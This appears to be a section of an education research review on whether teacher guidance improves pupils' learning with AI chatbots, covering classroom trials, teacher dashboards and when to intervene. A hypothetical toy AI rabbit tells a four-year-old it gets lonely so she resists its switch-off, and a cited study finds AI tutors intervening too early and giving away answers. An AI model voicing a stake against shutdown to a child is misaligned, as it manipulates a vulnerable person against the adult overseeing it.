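### Whether guidance adds anything to the AI alone

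All this takes time, and pupils might learn just as much if the teacher only handed out the laptops. Testing that requires comparing two groups that use the same AI, where only one group gets the teacher's guidance. Two of the largest trials in schools did not make this comparison.

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a World Bank after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. Over six weeks in 2024, pupils of about 15 at nine schools could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot. Their teachers had three days of training. In the first session, they introduced Copilot and warned pupils that it could give false answers and that they could come to rely on it too much. Teachers began each later session by giving pupils a prompt that the programme's designers had written to make Copilot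 act as a tutor. The pairs then talked to Copilot freely while teachers walked round keeping them on task. The session ended with a discussion of what the pupils had learned and found difficult. The teachers didn't teach English directly.

Pupils who volunteered and won a place by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than volunteers who missed out. This puts the average participant ahead of about 59% of the comparison group. The lottery makes the gain convincing, but the comparison pupils had neither the AI nor the sessions, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the teachers' guidance, from Copilot, or from up to 18 extra hours of English.

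Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a similar gain in mathematics, 0.26 standard deviations, from a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers built Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, into half of their weekly lessons, while the comparison classes had standard lessons. Because the AI was part of existing lessons, extra time is less likely to explain the gain here than in Nigeria, but this design doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution either.

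It is also not obvious that a teacher is necessary. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana by Henkel and colleagues (2024), in which pupils studied mathematics independently with an AI tutor for an hour a week and gained 0.36 standard deviations. The two studies differ too much in subject, software and country to compare directly, but the Ghanaian result makes it harder to attribute the Nigerian gain to teachers' guidance without testing the effect of that guidance.

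*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of human help. In two randomised trials in American school districts, children in the first five grades used an AI reading platform, either independently or in small groups with a helper. The helpers encouraged the children, agreed norms with the group and dealt with technical problems, but didn't teach reading. They spent about half of each 30-minute session on conversation, leaving about 15 minutes for the platform.

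Nearly half of the children working independently never used the platform. Those with a helper used it for one more minute a week in one district and about four more in the other, and read 71% and 80% more stories. Their reading scores didn't improve. Average use was far below the provider's recommended 30 minutes a week, so better scores would have been surprising. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school pupils in the other, so the trials isolate the effect of a helper's support but not of a teacher's guidance.

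*The human touch in AI* (Ma and Chen, 2025) comes closer to isolating the teacher's effect. The study divided 150 students at three Chinese universities into three groups, which played AI language games with a teacher's support, played the same games without it, or used quiz games without AI. After 16 weeks, scores on the IELTS English test (marked from 0 to 9) had risen by 1.45 in the group with a teacher's support, 0.92 in the group without it, and 0.31 in the quiz group. Teachers explained the AI's feedback and, in 68% of the observed sessions with support, overrode its scoring errors.

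But the supported group also got more teaching. One student couldn't correct a mispronounced word from the AI's feedback until a teacher demonstrated the tongue position with a mirror. That pronunciation lesson was valuable, but it might have helped without any AI. The two AI groups also used different devices. Some of the statistics are inconsistent too, because the unexplained variation in the main test is about four times what the reported spread of scores would allow. The study supports the idea that teachers add something, but the size of the difference is doubtful.

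*Artificial intelligence-assisted vocabulary teaching*, a meta-analysis, also does not settle the question. The average effect was about 1.45 where a teacher led or assisted and 0.86 where none took part, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two averages also come from separate studies, which differed in more than the teacher's involvement.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises two other trials, which tested guidance without a teacher and had different results. In a trial by Hou and colleagues (2026), apparently a different team from the one behind *Bespoke Bots*, 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured framework for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations above students who had only lecture slides, while those who used AI without the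 framework scored about the same as the slides group. In a trial by Franco and colleagues (2026), 572 students learned Esperanto, and some of those with ChatGPT received brief written advice on using it to learn. Students with ChatGPT did no better than a group without AI, whether or not they received the advice. The framework may have helped more because it shapes every question a student asks, whereas a student can read a page of advice once and forget it.

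In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those allowed to use AI received no guidance, yet scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use it, so these two groups of AI users may have differed from the start. If the way they used AI did make the difference, a teacher's task is to get pupils to use it for explanations instead of having it write for them.

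Teaching can change those habits, at least among adults. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, tried four kinds of brief instruction in a university programming course. The share of prompts aimed at learning rose by 8 to 51 percentage points, with larger gains where the instruction was designed to be more engaging, and the gains were still there six weeks later. Final exam results didn't differ between the four conditions. The first study in *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) covered 111 pupils in six secondary classrooms in East Asia, but it examined prompting and confidence, not whether pupils learned more of a subject.

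None of these trials compared schoolchildren using the same AI with and without guidance from their own teacher. There is decent evidence that guidance changes how people use AI, but much weaker evidence that it helps them learn more. That is enough to justify a five-minute demonstration, but these trials haven't shown that a school can count on guidance to turn a general chatbot into a good tutor.

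### A child who can't read

Suppose a preschool has a talking AI rabbit. One four-year-old, who can't read yet, is sure it has feelings. She cries when the teacher reaches to switch it off at lunchtime, because the rabbit has told her it gets lonely.

The ToyTalk children were at least about three years older than her, so applying that study to her takes some guesswork. But many of them read and wrote with difficulty, and several of their teachers' adaptations relied on talk, drawing, movement and familiar stories. Demonstration should therefore work well at her age. The teacher can sit in a circle with the children and ask the rabbit something, help them agree on a question, and then let each child try. The teacher can also repeat a small child's question if the rabbit can't make it out. If the rabbit stops talking altogether, the children can still use it as a soft toy.

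Rules have to be few and spoken, and tying them to a place helps. "The rabbit stays on the carpet" is easy to remember and keeps the rabbit where an adult can hear it.

Explaining what the AI is will be much harder. Even at the ToyTalk camp, children sometimes didn't understand words like "hallucination" and "trustworthiness" after the teachers had taught them. They seem to have found it easier to understand that people had given the toys their rules. If the rabbit has settings, the teacher could change its name or voice in front of the children, so that they see a person deciding what it does.

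A child who can't look anything up can still question an answer if she can check it with her own eyes. The teacher might ask the rabbit whether it is hungry and offer it a carrot. It may say "yum", but the carrot will still be there. The child might conclude that the rabbit was wrong, was pretending, or wasn't very hungry. She can't check whether the rabbit is lonely by looking, so this method can't settle the belief that upset her.

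The teacher may not need to settle whether the rabbit has feelings. Children often treat an ordinary teddy bear as if it did, and adults seldom correct them, but a teddy bear never asks anyone to stay. The practical aim is for the child to be able to leave the rabbit when it's time for lunch, and to go to a person when she is sad herself. A South African teacher in *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?* (2025) used Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of mutual care, to make a similar point in lessons, telling pupils that some reassurance can come only from a human being. A four-year-old is more likely to learn this from an adult who comforts her each time she is sad than from a discussion.

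Saying that the rabbit is going to sleep would probably get her to lunch, but it would also confirm her belief. "It doesn't get lonely. People made it say that" is true and short enough for her to follow, though she may not accept it from a teacher who is holding the switch. If the teacher can choose the toy or change its settings, a toy that never says it is lonely would be better.

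## How a teacher sees what pupils are doing with the AI

At the ToyTalk camp, the boy with the caterpillar question got help because his teacher saw what he had asked. But a class typing to a chatbot produces far more text than one adult can read, so a teacher may miss problems that need correcting.

In a hypothetical class, 30 pupils each have a chatbot conversation that grows by 100 words a minute, counting both sides, for a total of 3,000 words a minute. A teacher who did nothing but read, at 240 words a minute, would see 8% of them. Liu and colleagues report an average of 19 conversations per activity in the Washington pilot. If 19 pupils typed at once at the same rate, the teacher would see about 13%. Teachers also have other things to do during a lesson, so they would read even less. Any way of keeping track of the class therefore involves choosing which parts of the conversations to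 read, or reading something shorter in their place.

### Walking round and reading transcripts

Walking round needs no software, and it gives the teacher information that no chat contains. Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, report that teachers whose classes used tutoring software learned much of what they knew from pupils' faces and body language. But visits to each desk are short, averaging about 24 seconds in pilot lessons for the same project. At that rate, visiting thirty pupils takes 12 minutes, not counting the walk between desks, and the teacher has time to read fewer than 100 words at each stop. A pupil who wrongly thinks the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases can look busy and content from a distance, and the sentence that shows the mistake may have scrolled off the screen by the time the teacher arrives.

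Visiting every pupil avoids singling one out. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Nagashima, 2026) quotes a teacher who worried that going straight to one pupil would look like "general suspicion" that the pupil was struggling. The teacher preferred to move around the room and check on pupils from time to time.

Full transcripts contain everything pupils typed into the tool, which makes them slow to read. If the imaginary class talks to its chatbot for half an hour, it produces 90,000 words, and the teacher needs more than six hours to read them. Transcripts are therefore most useful for checking on one pupil after something else has drawn the teacher's attention. They also leave out anything pupils do in another tab, so when a pupil pastes in an answer from ChatGPT, as some pupils did in Washington, it can look like the pupil's own work.

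### What teachers want from a dashboard

The middle-school teachers in Riahi and colleagues' workshops also wanted a dashboard to show them who was ahead or behind, which step of a worksheet or stage of a piece of writing each pupil had reached, and who was struggling. One hoped to see where pupils were "in their content knowledge". They didn't want to read every chat. One said a flag "would be our go-to", and teachers generally preferred a summary, with the option of opening a pupil's history when something looked wrong.

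They also feared seeing too much. One warned that parents might not want a teacher "watching what my kid's doing at all times". The teachers hadn't yet taught with the dashboard, so some of these hopes and worries might change once they use it in class.

The teachers want to know both whether a pupil is active and what the pupil understands, which are easy to confuse. Software can measure activity by counting minutes since the last message, steps completed and time spent, but a person or a program has to infer what the pupil understands.

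An intelligent tutoring system can infer fairly well which skill a pupil is missing, because its designers worked out in advance what a correct step looks like. If a pupil turns x + 3 = 7 into x = 10, the error is good evidence of the gap. A conversation about the Moon has no predefined correct steps, so a chatbot dashboard usually relies on a language model to judge what the pupil wrote.

Status indicators, such as coloured cards or icons beside each name, tend to hide this difference. SchoolAI, a company that sells classroom chatbots, says its dashboard sorts pupils into four levels of mastery, from "Beginning" to "Excelling", based on how they perform against outcomes the teacher set. That is much closer to what the teachers wanted than a count of messages. But a teacher glancing at a label can't tell whether it rests on twenty careful answers or one lucky word.

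### Summaries that hide the chats

An AI can also write the teacher a short summary of each conversation. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes MRDash, a prototype that does this and hides the raw chats by default.

When a student finishes a session with the AI tutor, a second AI analyses the conversation. It sorts the student's messages into planning, monitoring (which includes debugging) and improving a solution. It then writes a few sentences on what the student was trying to do and what they found difficult, and lists possible risks, such as relying on direct answers. Because the report arrives after the session, it can help a teacher plan the next lesson but not step in while the student is working.

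Six university instructors and eight students tried MRDash in a three-hour workshop, with about half an hour to explore it. It summarised chats from 22 students on a programming course in 2024. The instructors gave it 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.0 for trustworthiness. The trust score is hard to interpret because the instructors couldn't open the chats to check the summaries. One asked for that option, at least for students at risk. A summary that left out the Earth's shadow would read just as smoothly as one that mentioned it, so the instructors were probably rating how believable the summaries looked.

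### Live alerts in ClassAid

ClassAid, a system for programming classes, gives the instructor a dashboard during the lesson. Each student has a card with a score for every finished task, and charts show which students mostly ask for answers and which coding errors are common. The instructor can also open any conversation in full. *ClassAid* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in one 75-minute class of 54 computer science graduate students, with an instructor and two teaching assistants watching the dashboard.

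The system also raises three kinds of alert:

- the AI, when left to choose its own kind of help, has given direct technical help three times in a row;
- a student has marked three of the AI's messages as unhelpful within one task;
- a student has finished a task in under three minutes.

Fifteen alerts went off during the class, but the instructor looked through the logs of 46 of the 54 students. The reasons included repeated requests for answers, coding problems and low scores as well as alerts, so the alerts alone evidently missed some students whose logs were worth reading. The AI sent 1,107 messages in about 50 minutes of work, or 22 a minute. Even three adults probably couldn't have read them all as they arrived, and a schoolteacher would usually be alone.

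An alert detects only the problems its designer anticipated. The alert for unhelpful messages relies on students pressing "dislike", which the whole class did only 24 times, and a student who believes a wrong answer has no reason to press it.

ClassAid tries to estimate the level of thinking behind each question, from recalling a fact to creating something new. Two instructors checked these labels on 274 questions and judged 93% and 91% of them fully correct. That is a good result, but the labels only describe the kind of question a student asked. "How does the Earth's shadow make a half Moon?" might well get a high label because it calls for an explanation, even though it wrongly assumes that the Earth's shadow causes the half Moon.

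In the trial's most convincing example, the dashboard showed the same error spreading across the class. The instructor had forgotten to explain a concept, so she explained it to everybody. This took hardly any reading, because she only needed to know that the mistake was common, not who had written what. Class-wide totals may be the most practical answer to the 8% problem, at least for mistakes that many pupils share.

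Eight university educators later tried the dashboard on recordings from the class. They liked it, but one complained that information about a student's behaviour was scattered across several views. Another pointed out that a teacher could see which students kept asking for answers but had to search by hand for what those students had asked.

Harmless text can also set off alerts. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that has sued over school surveillance, says monitoring software has flagged Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*. That software monitors pupils' general online activity rather than chatbot lessons, but a classroom alert that reacts to words without their context has the same weakness. Teachers then have to check the false alarms, which takes up some of the reading time the alerts were meant to save.

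### Lumilo and the search for later trials

None of this shows that pupils learn more when a teacher has a dashboard. The best evidence on that question is a trial from before chatbots, which Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2018.

Lumilo was a pair of smart glasses that showed the teacher an icon above each pupil's head, driven by the tutoring system the pupil was using. The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning* says that "Zzz" meant a pupil had done no work for two minutes, while other alerts marked pupils who clicked through hints without thinking or kept getting answers wrong. The teacher could select a pupil to see examples of that pupil's recent errors. Holstein and Aleven say that teachers often used these examples to second-guess the system's diagnosis.

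The trial involved 343 middle-school pupils in 18 classes, with eight teachers. The researchers assigned each class at random to one of three groups. In some classes, the teacher wore the full glasses. In others, the teacher wore glasses that showed no icons or analysis and could only display a chosen pupil's screen from a distance. In the rest, the teacher walked round as usual. Pupils took a test on linear equations, worked with the tutoring system for two lessons, and took another test. The researchers left out 57 pupils who had missed a day and compared the remaining 286.

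Pupils learned most when the teacher had the full glasses, and those with the lowest starting scores benefited most. But more than half of the gain over ordinary lessons also appeared with the limited glasses, according to The Hechinger Report. Tes reports that pupils in those classes were less likely to "game" the software, and the researchers suggested that knowing the teacher could watch had motivated them. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because even the limited glasses let teachers see screens they would otherwise have missed.

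The rest of the gain came from the analysis, so Lumilo is evidence in favour of dashboards, though the evidence is narrow. The trial covered two lessons on one topic, all the teachers had at least five years' experience, and the icons depended on software that could recognise a wrong step in algebra. Holstein expected the effect of being watched to fade once the glasses stopped being a novelty.

He had planned a large national study for April 2020, but the pandemic closed schools. A successor is now under way. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) records a grant of about $2 million from the research arm of the US education department to develop and pilot Lumilo 2, which is also for tutoring software, by June 2027.

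No published trial seems to have compared classes that use the same chatbot with and without a dashboard for the teacher. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, partly because a 75-minute class was too short to include one. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, which ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Access to Khan Academy and its chatbot tutor, Khanmigo, raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Because the experiment tested the software as a whole, it can't show whether a dashboard would have added anything.

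Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes another trial, in which a human tutor reviewed the AI's replies to pupils' maths questions. The results were good, but a tutor who checks the replies is in a very different position from a teacher who sees 8% of them.

### What England expects products to report

The Department for Education has decided some of what teachers in England should see. The January 2026 version of its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, calls for products to log both what pupils type and what the AI replies. Products should also report regularly to teachers on:

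- how often pupils ask the AI to do their thinking for them, and how much of it the AI does;
- how long each pupil uses the product;
- how personal and emotional each pupil's use is, judged by the nature of the information exchanged, "without directly disclosing the content".

The standards suggest signs of cognitive offloading, such as pasting text into an answer box or accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of the answer. Software can easily count these actions, but some will be innocent, since a pupil may paste in a paragraph they wrote elsewhere the night before.

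The rule on emotional engagement is a compromise. It keeps a pupil's words private while letting the teacher know that the conversation has become personal. But a teacher who knows only that a pupil has been talking about family can't tell a new puppy from a frightening evening at home. (Alerts about distress are a separate duty and go to the safeguarding lead.)

All three reports measure activity. For the pupil in the Earth's shadow example, they would show ten minutes of use, no offloading and nothing emotional, which is close to a perfect record. A school could buy a product that meets all of these reporting duties and still know little about what its pupils understand.

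The standards are guidance, aimed mainly at developers and suppliers. They don't define "regularly", so a weekly email might be enough, which wouldn't help a teacher during a lesson. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples of what the standards mean in practice, for an online resource that the university is developing with the department.

The department expects companies to store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, let only authorised staff see it, and use it only for those purposes. This is in tension with the duty to log every message. A company could argue that monitoring requires the whole log, in which case the limit would exclude very little data.

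### Whether pupils stay honest when teachers can look

The main objection to watching pupils' AI use is that it changes what they write. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) argues that pupils who know their words may be stored and analysed could stop learning by trial and error, because they fear the shame of being wrong. If so, a dashboard would also mislead the teacher, because it would miss the misconceptions pupils no longer typed. Some pupils already feel judged. A 14-year-old in Nagashima's study described school as a place where teachers only tell you what you can't do and should do better.

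The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a research summary from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, reports that about half of pupils were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew they were being monitored. Among pupils with a learning difference or physical disability, the share was more than six in ten. Education Week (2022) reported from the same survey that about 80% were more careful about what they searched for, which is partly what schools want. The pupils were describing software that tracks school accounts and devices generally, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The survey makes it likely that many pupils hold something back, but it can't show how many would avoid asking a chatbot a basic question, such as what a denominator is.

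Defenders of dashboards reply that summaries, together with clear notice to pupils, reduce the problem. A pupil has less to be embarrassed about if the teacher reads "still unsure why the Moon changes shape" rather than every attempt. The eight students who tried MRDash mostly agreed, and rated their comfort with what it shared at 4.25 out of 5. Still, one didn't want instructors to know how many questions a student had asked, a figure that looks harmless and that many dashboards display. Another thought that "immature ideas or incorrect hypotheses" should stay private.

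That wish is understandable, but incorrect hypotheses are what a teacher most needs to know about. A summary too vague to mention the Earth's shadow spares the pupil embarrassment but leaves the mistake uncorrected. Whole-class totals avoid some of this conflict, because "nine people think it's the Earth's shadow" doesn't identify any pupil.

Pupils are entitled to know that they are being monitored, and the British data regulator's code says that children should be clearly told if someone is tracking them. But if pupils go quiet because they know they are monitored, telling them about it won't fix that. Telling them can help those who think they are watched more than they are, especially if the teacher can truthfully add that nothing in the chat affects their marks. One of the MRDash students warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism would set teachers and students against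 each other and make students less willing to use AI tools.

Some pupils may be relieved that the teacher can see their conversations with the AI. More than half of the ClassAid students interviewed said they would rather take a difficulty to an AI than to the instructor, mainly out of shyness. One didn't mind the instructor knowing about a problem, but found asking directly "intimidating". When the teacher can read the conversation, such a student can ask for help without raising a hand. But there were only ten interviews, all with graduate students who knew that their performance wouldn't affect their grades.

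Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe whether students ask for less help once a dashboard is in regular use. Nobody seems to have tested this with schoolchildren and a chatbot either, although the experiment would be fairly simple. Several classes would use the same chatbot. The teacher could read everything in some classes, a summary in others and nothing in the rest. The researchers would tell each class truthfully how much the teacher could see, and count how many pupils told the chatbot they didn't understand.

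## When a teacher steps in, and for whom

A teacher who could see every conversation would still have to choose whom to help. The case for relying on teachers holds only if they step in for the right pupil, in time, and if stepping in helps. Most of the evidence comes from tutoring systems, which record pupils' work in enough detail for researchers to compare it with the teacher's movements.

### The decisions in a single visit

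A visit to a pupil's desk often lasts less than a minute but involves at least five decisions. The teacher chooses *which pupil* to help, usually from several who could use it. Something *prompts* the visit, such as a raised hand, an alert, a frown or the teacher's route round the room. The teacher also decides *how long to wait*, *what kind of help* to give and *when to withdraw*.

For *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine maths teachers who use tutoring software in class, and sorted the help the teachers described into three kinds. Help with content included correcting errors and breaking a problem into steps. When a pupil has written nothing, one teacher does the first step and asks, "Now, what would you add to this?" Encouragement ranged from praise to a short break for a pupil who seemed overwhelmed. Technical help meant showing pupils how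 to find their next task, or fixing the software when it lagged.

A teacher can waste a visit by giving the wrong kind of help, such as telling a pupil whose page has frozen "You can do this", or only checking that the page works when the pupil has misunderstood negative numbers.

Most of the nine teachers preferred to let classmates try to help before stepping in themselves, and one estimated that pupils working together solve the problem 70% of the time. Another said that a pupil who had already had help twice in a lesson should probably get one-to-one time later, so that the rest of the class wasn't left waiting.

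### Helping too early or too late

The hardest decision may be how long to wait before stepping in. A pupil who gets help too early loses the chance to do the thinking that the problem was meant to practise, but one who gets it too late may already have given up or repeated a mistake until it became a habit. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma.

Late help is easier to notice. It leaves a pupil visibly stuck, whereas early help usually produces a right answer and a grateful pupil.

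A right answer can be a poor sign of learning, however. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of a course on mathematical proof, researchers chose at random which students could use an AI support system first. Those students scored about 2.6 points higher on homework than the others, after adjustment for their earlier marks. On an exam without AI they did no better, averaging about 70, against about 72 for the students who had waited. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) bases the finding in its title on an experiment in which paid participants worked on fractions. Some could ask ChatGPT for hints, answers or full solutions, but only on some of the problems.

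In both experiments, people could get help whenever they wanted it. A teacher can stop after a hint, but may be tempted to give the answer and move on when six pupils have their hands up.

Starting with a small hint reduces the risk, because it does little damage if it comes too early. Pupils seem to like this approach. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 Chinese secondary pupils about AI tutors for maths. When stuck, 66% wanted a hint so that they could continue thinking, and only 3% wanted the answer. If the tutor could detect that they were stuck, about half wanted small hints first and stronger help later, while a quarter wanted help only when they asked. However, these pupils were answering a questionnaire, and their preferences may change when they are rushing to finish their work.

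A teacher can also look at whether a pupil's attempts are changing. A pupil who tries a different method each time is probably still learning from the problem, while one who repeats the same error with new numbers probably isn't.

### Which pupils get the help

The teachers Jin and colleagues interviewed wanted to share their attention fairly, and several described ways of making sure they missed nobody. Among the pupil states that Lumilo's icons display, they most often gave top priority to idleness and misuse of the software, such as rapid guessing. One teacher would deal with idleness first and learning difficulties afterwards.

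To find out whom teachers help in practice, the researchers analysed 1.4 million actions by 339 pupils in 14 American classes during the 2022–23 school year. The pupils used MATHia, an intelligent tutoring system for maths. Its dashboard has a "Mark as Helped" button, which teachers can press after helping a pupil. The researchers counted one pupil's work in one lesson as a session, which gave 9,565 classwork sessions.

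Pupils with no earlier recorded help received some in 2.6% of their sessions, compared with 6.8% for pupils whom the teacher had already helped. The odds of receiving help (the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it) were therefore about 2.7 times as high for pupils helped before. After the researchers allowed for idleness, class size and lasting differences between pupils and between classes, the ratio fell to 1.32. Help was "sticky", in the words of the paper's title, but these factors accounted for most of the raw difference.

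Idle pupils had nearly three times the odds of getting a teacher's help in the same session, but a slightly lower chance of getting it in the next. Teachers may treat idleness as a passing problem but remember pupils they have helped as ones to check on again.

A teacher who keeps going back to the same pupils isn't necessarily being unfair. Those pupils may find the work hardest, in which case the teacher is right to return. They may also ask for help more often, or sit where the teacher tends to stand. The logs don't show which of these reasons applies. A teacher who aims to be fair may also try either to give everyone equal time or to give more time to those who need it.

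A more serious problem is that the study depends on teachers pressing a button to record their visits. Only 364 of the 9,565 sessions contain a recorded visit. With about 15 pupils working at a time, that is roughly three recorded visits in every five lessons, and teachers surely help more often than that. The researchers chose these classes because their teachers used the button relatively often, so records from other classes would probably be even less complete. The gaps could also create some of the stickiness, because until a teacher first presses the button, every session is counted as having no earlier help and no current help, however much the teacher gave.

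Jin, Borchers and colleagues, in *Who to Help?* (2025), had already analysed largely the same data in 15-minute slices. They compared what led teachers to help and what led pupils to ask the software for a hint. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means the pupil's state made teacher help or a hint request more likely.

| State the software detected | Help from the teacher | Pupil's request for a hint |
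|---|---|---|
| Idle for at least two minutes | 3.26 | 0.93 (not significant) |
| Struggling: three or more attempts at a skill without mastering it | 0.78 (not significant) | 2.46 |
| Misusing the software | 0.79 (not significant) | 1.11 (not significant) |

Struggling pupils turned to the software, while teachers went to pupils who had stopped working. The researchers call this a mismatch between what pupils need and whom teachers help. They may well be right, since a teacher can see idleness from across the room but can't easily see struggle. But the estimate for struggle is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 2.75), so teachers may have neglected struggling pupils or strongly favoured them.

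Position sensors record a teacher's visits to pupils without anyone having to remember to press a button. In *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of Teacher Practices in Supporting Student Learning and Engagement*, Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues (2023) had one experienced teacher wear a sensor for three days of algebra lessons with 85 pupils aged about 12 or 13. Only 14% of visits were to the pupil who had been struggling or disengaged the longest. When the researchers showed the teacher a picture of the visits, the teacher picked out a boy at the back and said, "he's the kid who is struggling, but I was hardly there".

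Even with the best settings the researchers found, the sensors detected only about 17% of the visits that human observers had marked, and many of the detected visits were probably false. The 14% is therefore a rough figure, and it comes from only one teacher, though that teacher's reaction suggests that the picture wasn't entirely wrong.

Pupils' priorities may also differ from their teachers'. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 74% wanted an AI tutor to help when they were stuck halfway through a problem, but only 23% wanted help when they were distracted. Many said they dealt with distraction themselves, by resting or listening to music. Teachers can't always accept that, because they are still responsible for a pupil who rests for half the lesson.

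### Whether the help works

In the MATHia data, teachers' help correlated weakly with pupils' learning in the same session (about 0.13). It didn't predict how many new skills a pupil would learn in the next session. Pupils who had recently learned new skills were slightly less likely to get help in the following session, which suggests that teachers turn their attention to those making less progress.

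These results might seem to show that a teacher's help wears off by the next lesson, but the measure of learning can't support that conclusion. Jin and colleagues counted a skill as learned when a statistical model first put the pupil's chance of getting a step right above 80%. The model estimates that chance with this formula:

> log-odds of a correct step = pupil's general level + ease of the skill + 0.0092 × number of earlier chances to practise it

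The model gives the same estimate to two pupils who have the same general level and have practised a skill equally often, even if one of them has just understood the skill after a teacher explained it. In the model, help can therefore raise the count of new skills only by getting a pupil through more practice.

The researchers give other reasons for caution. Pupils often work on different skills in the next lesson, and teachers tend to choose pupils who would have learned less anyway. In some of the recorded cases, teachers may also have helped by telling pupils the answer. The button records that a teacher helped, but not what the teacher said.

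The sensor study's results were more encouraging. After a teacher's visit, idleness fell by an average of 60% and struggle by 21%, although struggle rose sharply in one of the five classes. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because teachers often visit pupils who have been idle for a while, and some idle pupils start again by themselves.

Among pupils who spent the same total time with the teacher, those who had fewer, longer visits gained more on questions testing their understanding of algebra. This may be because explaining something takes longer than reminding a pupil to get on with the work. The pupils with the most difficulty may also have attracted many short visits. The teacher said that some pupils needed brief, frequent attention for reassurance, so a single long visit might not suit them.

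All these results are associations. The randomised Lumilo trial is better evidence that it matters where a teacher goes.

None of these studies involved chatbots, where idleness may be a less useful sign that a pupil needs help. A tutoring system waits for the pupil to enter a step, but a chatbot replies to almost anything, so a pupil who is completely lost can keep the conversation going until the lesson ends.

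### Dividing the work with a chatbot

Pupils can take their questions to a chatbot, which should leave the teacher with only the difficult ones. In *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how this worked at a middle school in South Korea. Over six weeks in 2024, 157 pupils aged 13 and 14 used WriteAid, a chatbot that helped them write in English. At the teacher's request, the researchers instructed the chatbot to guide pupils step by step instead of giving direct answers. They analysed messages from 133 pupils, and one researcher observed three 45-minute lessons.

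Pupils often took questions to the teacher first, including simple ones that WriteAid could have answered. The teacher kept redirecting them by asking, "Have you tried asking the model first?" Each redirection is itself a small intervention and takes some of the time that the chatbot was supposed to save.

The teacher still reported a net gain, with more time to walk round and check pupils' progress. But in each observed lesson, four or five of the 26 pupils took up most of the teacher's attention. Pupils who had rarely asked the teacher anything now asked even less, because the chatbot was easier to approach. They also asked the chatbot questions they would once have asked a classmate.

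The teacher also found it harder to notice common problems, because many of the questions went to the chatbot. Before WriteAid, hearing the same question several times was the teacher's cue to stop the class and explain a point of grammar.

Myung and colleagues recommend dividing questions by difficulty, with the chatbot answering those about spelling, vocabulary and basic grammar while the teacher concentrates on ideas and reasoning. Explaining this before the lesson would probably save the teacher a good deal of redirecting. But a pupil who asks how to spell "temple" may really want to know whether her paragraph is any good, and if the teacher sends her to the chatbot, she gets only the spelling. Teachers also learn what to reteach from simple questions, and they would hear fewer of them.

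*AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a report on a pilot with secondary teachers, describes an arrangement in which the teacher introduces the activity, the AI gives the first feedback, and the teacher then interprets that feedback and builds on it. Pupils valued the quick responses but wanted their teachers to see their work and stay involved. A summary of the most common questions helped teachers decide what to reteach, which would restore some of the information the Korean teacher had lost. This arrangement seems more promising because the teacher returns to the work even if a quiet pupil never asks for help.

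The Korean lessons also show a limit to giving hints first. In a close reading of 15 pupils' messages, those with low and middling marks expressed confusion or annoyance 11 or 12 times per writing session, against about four times for those with high marks. Most of it came in the second half of their conversations. Some pupils kept answering "I don't know" to hint after hint. For a beginner with ten minutes left, a complete example may be more useful than a fifth hint, and repeated answers of "I don't know" are a good reason for the teacher to go over.

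The study covered only one teacher at one school. The researchers didn't observe comparable lessons without WriteAid, so the claims about what changed rest largely on the teacher's memory. The language models behind WriteAid are also more than two years old, and newer ones may be better at stopping hints at the right time.

### Whether an AI could decide when to step in

Unlike a teacher, an AI can read every message as it arrives, but it must still judge when a pupil needs help. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models make that decision. One model played a pupil and wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Another played the teacher and read the reasoning 50 characters, or about ten words, at a time. After each piece it could wait or step in with a message, but it could step in only once.

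The four models that played the teacher stepped in on 90% of the problems, after seeing an average of 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the simulated pupil would have solved alone. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary didn't change the overall pattern.

The researchers also gave 30 of the brain teasers to 50 people recruited online. Half of these people read the reasoning piece by piece, as the models had. They stepped in less often than the models (74% against 94%) and later, after about three-quarters of the reasoning instead of a quarter. Their messages gave away the full solution 5% of the time, compared with 14% for the models.

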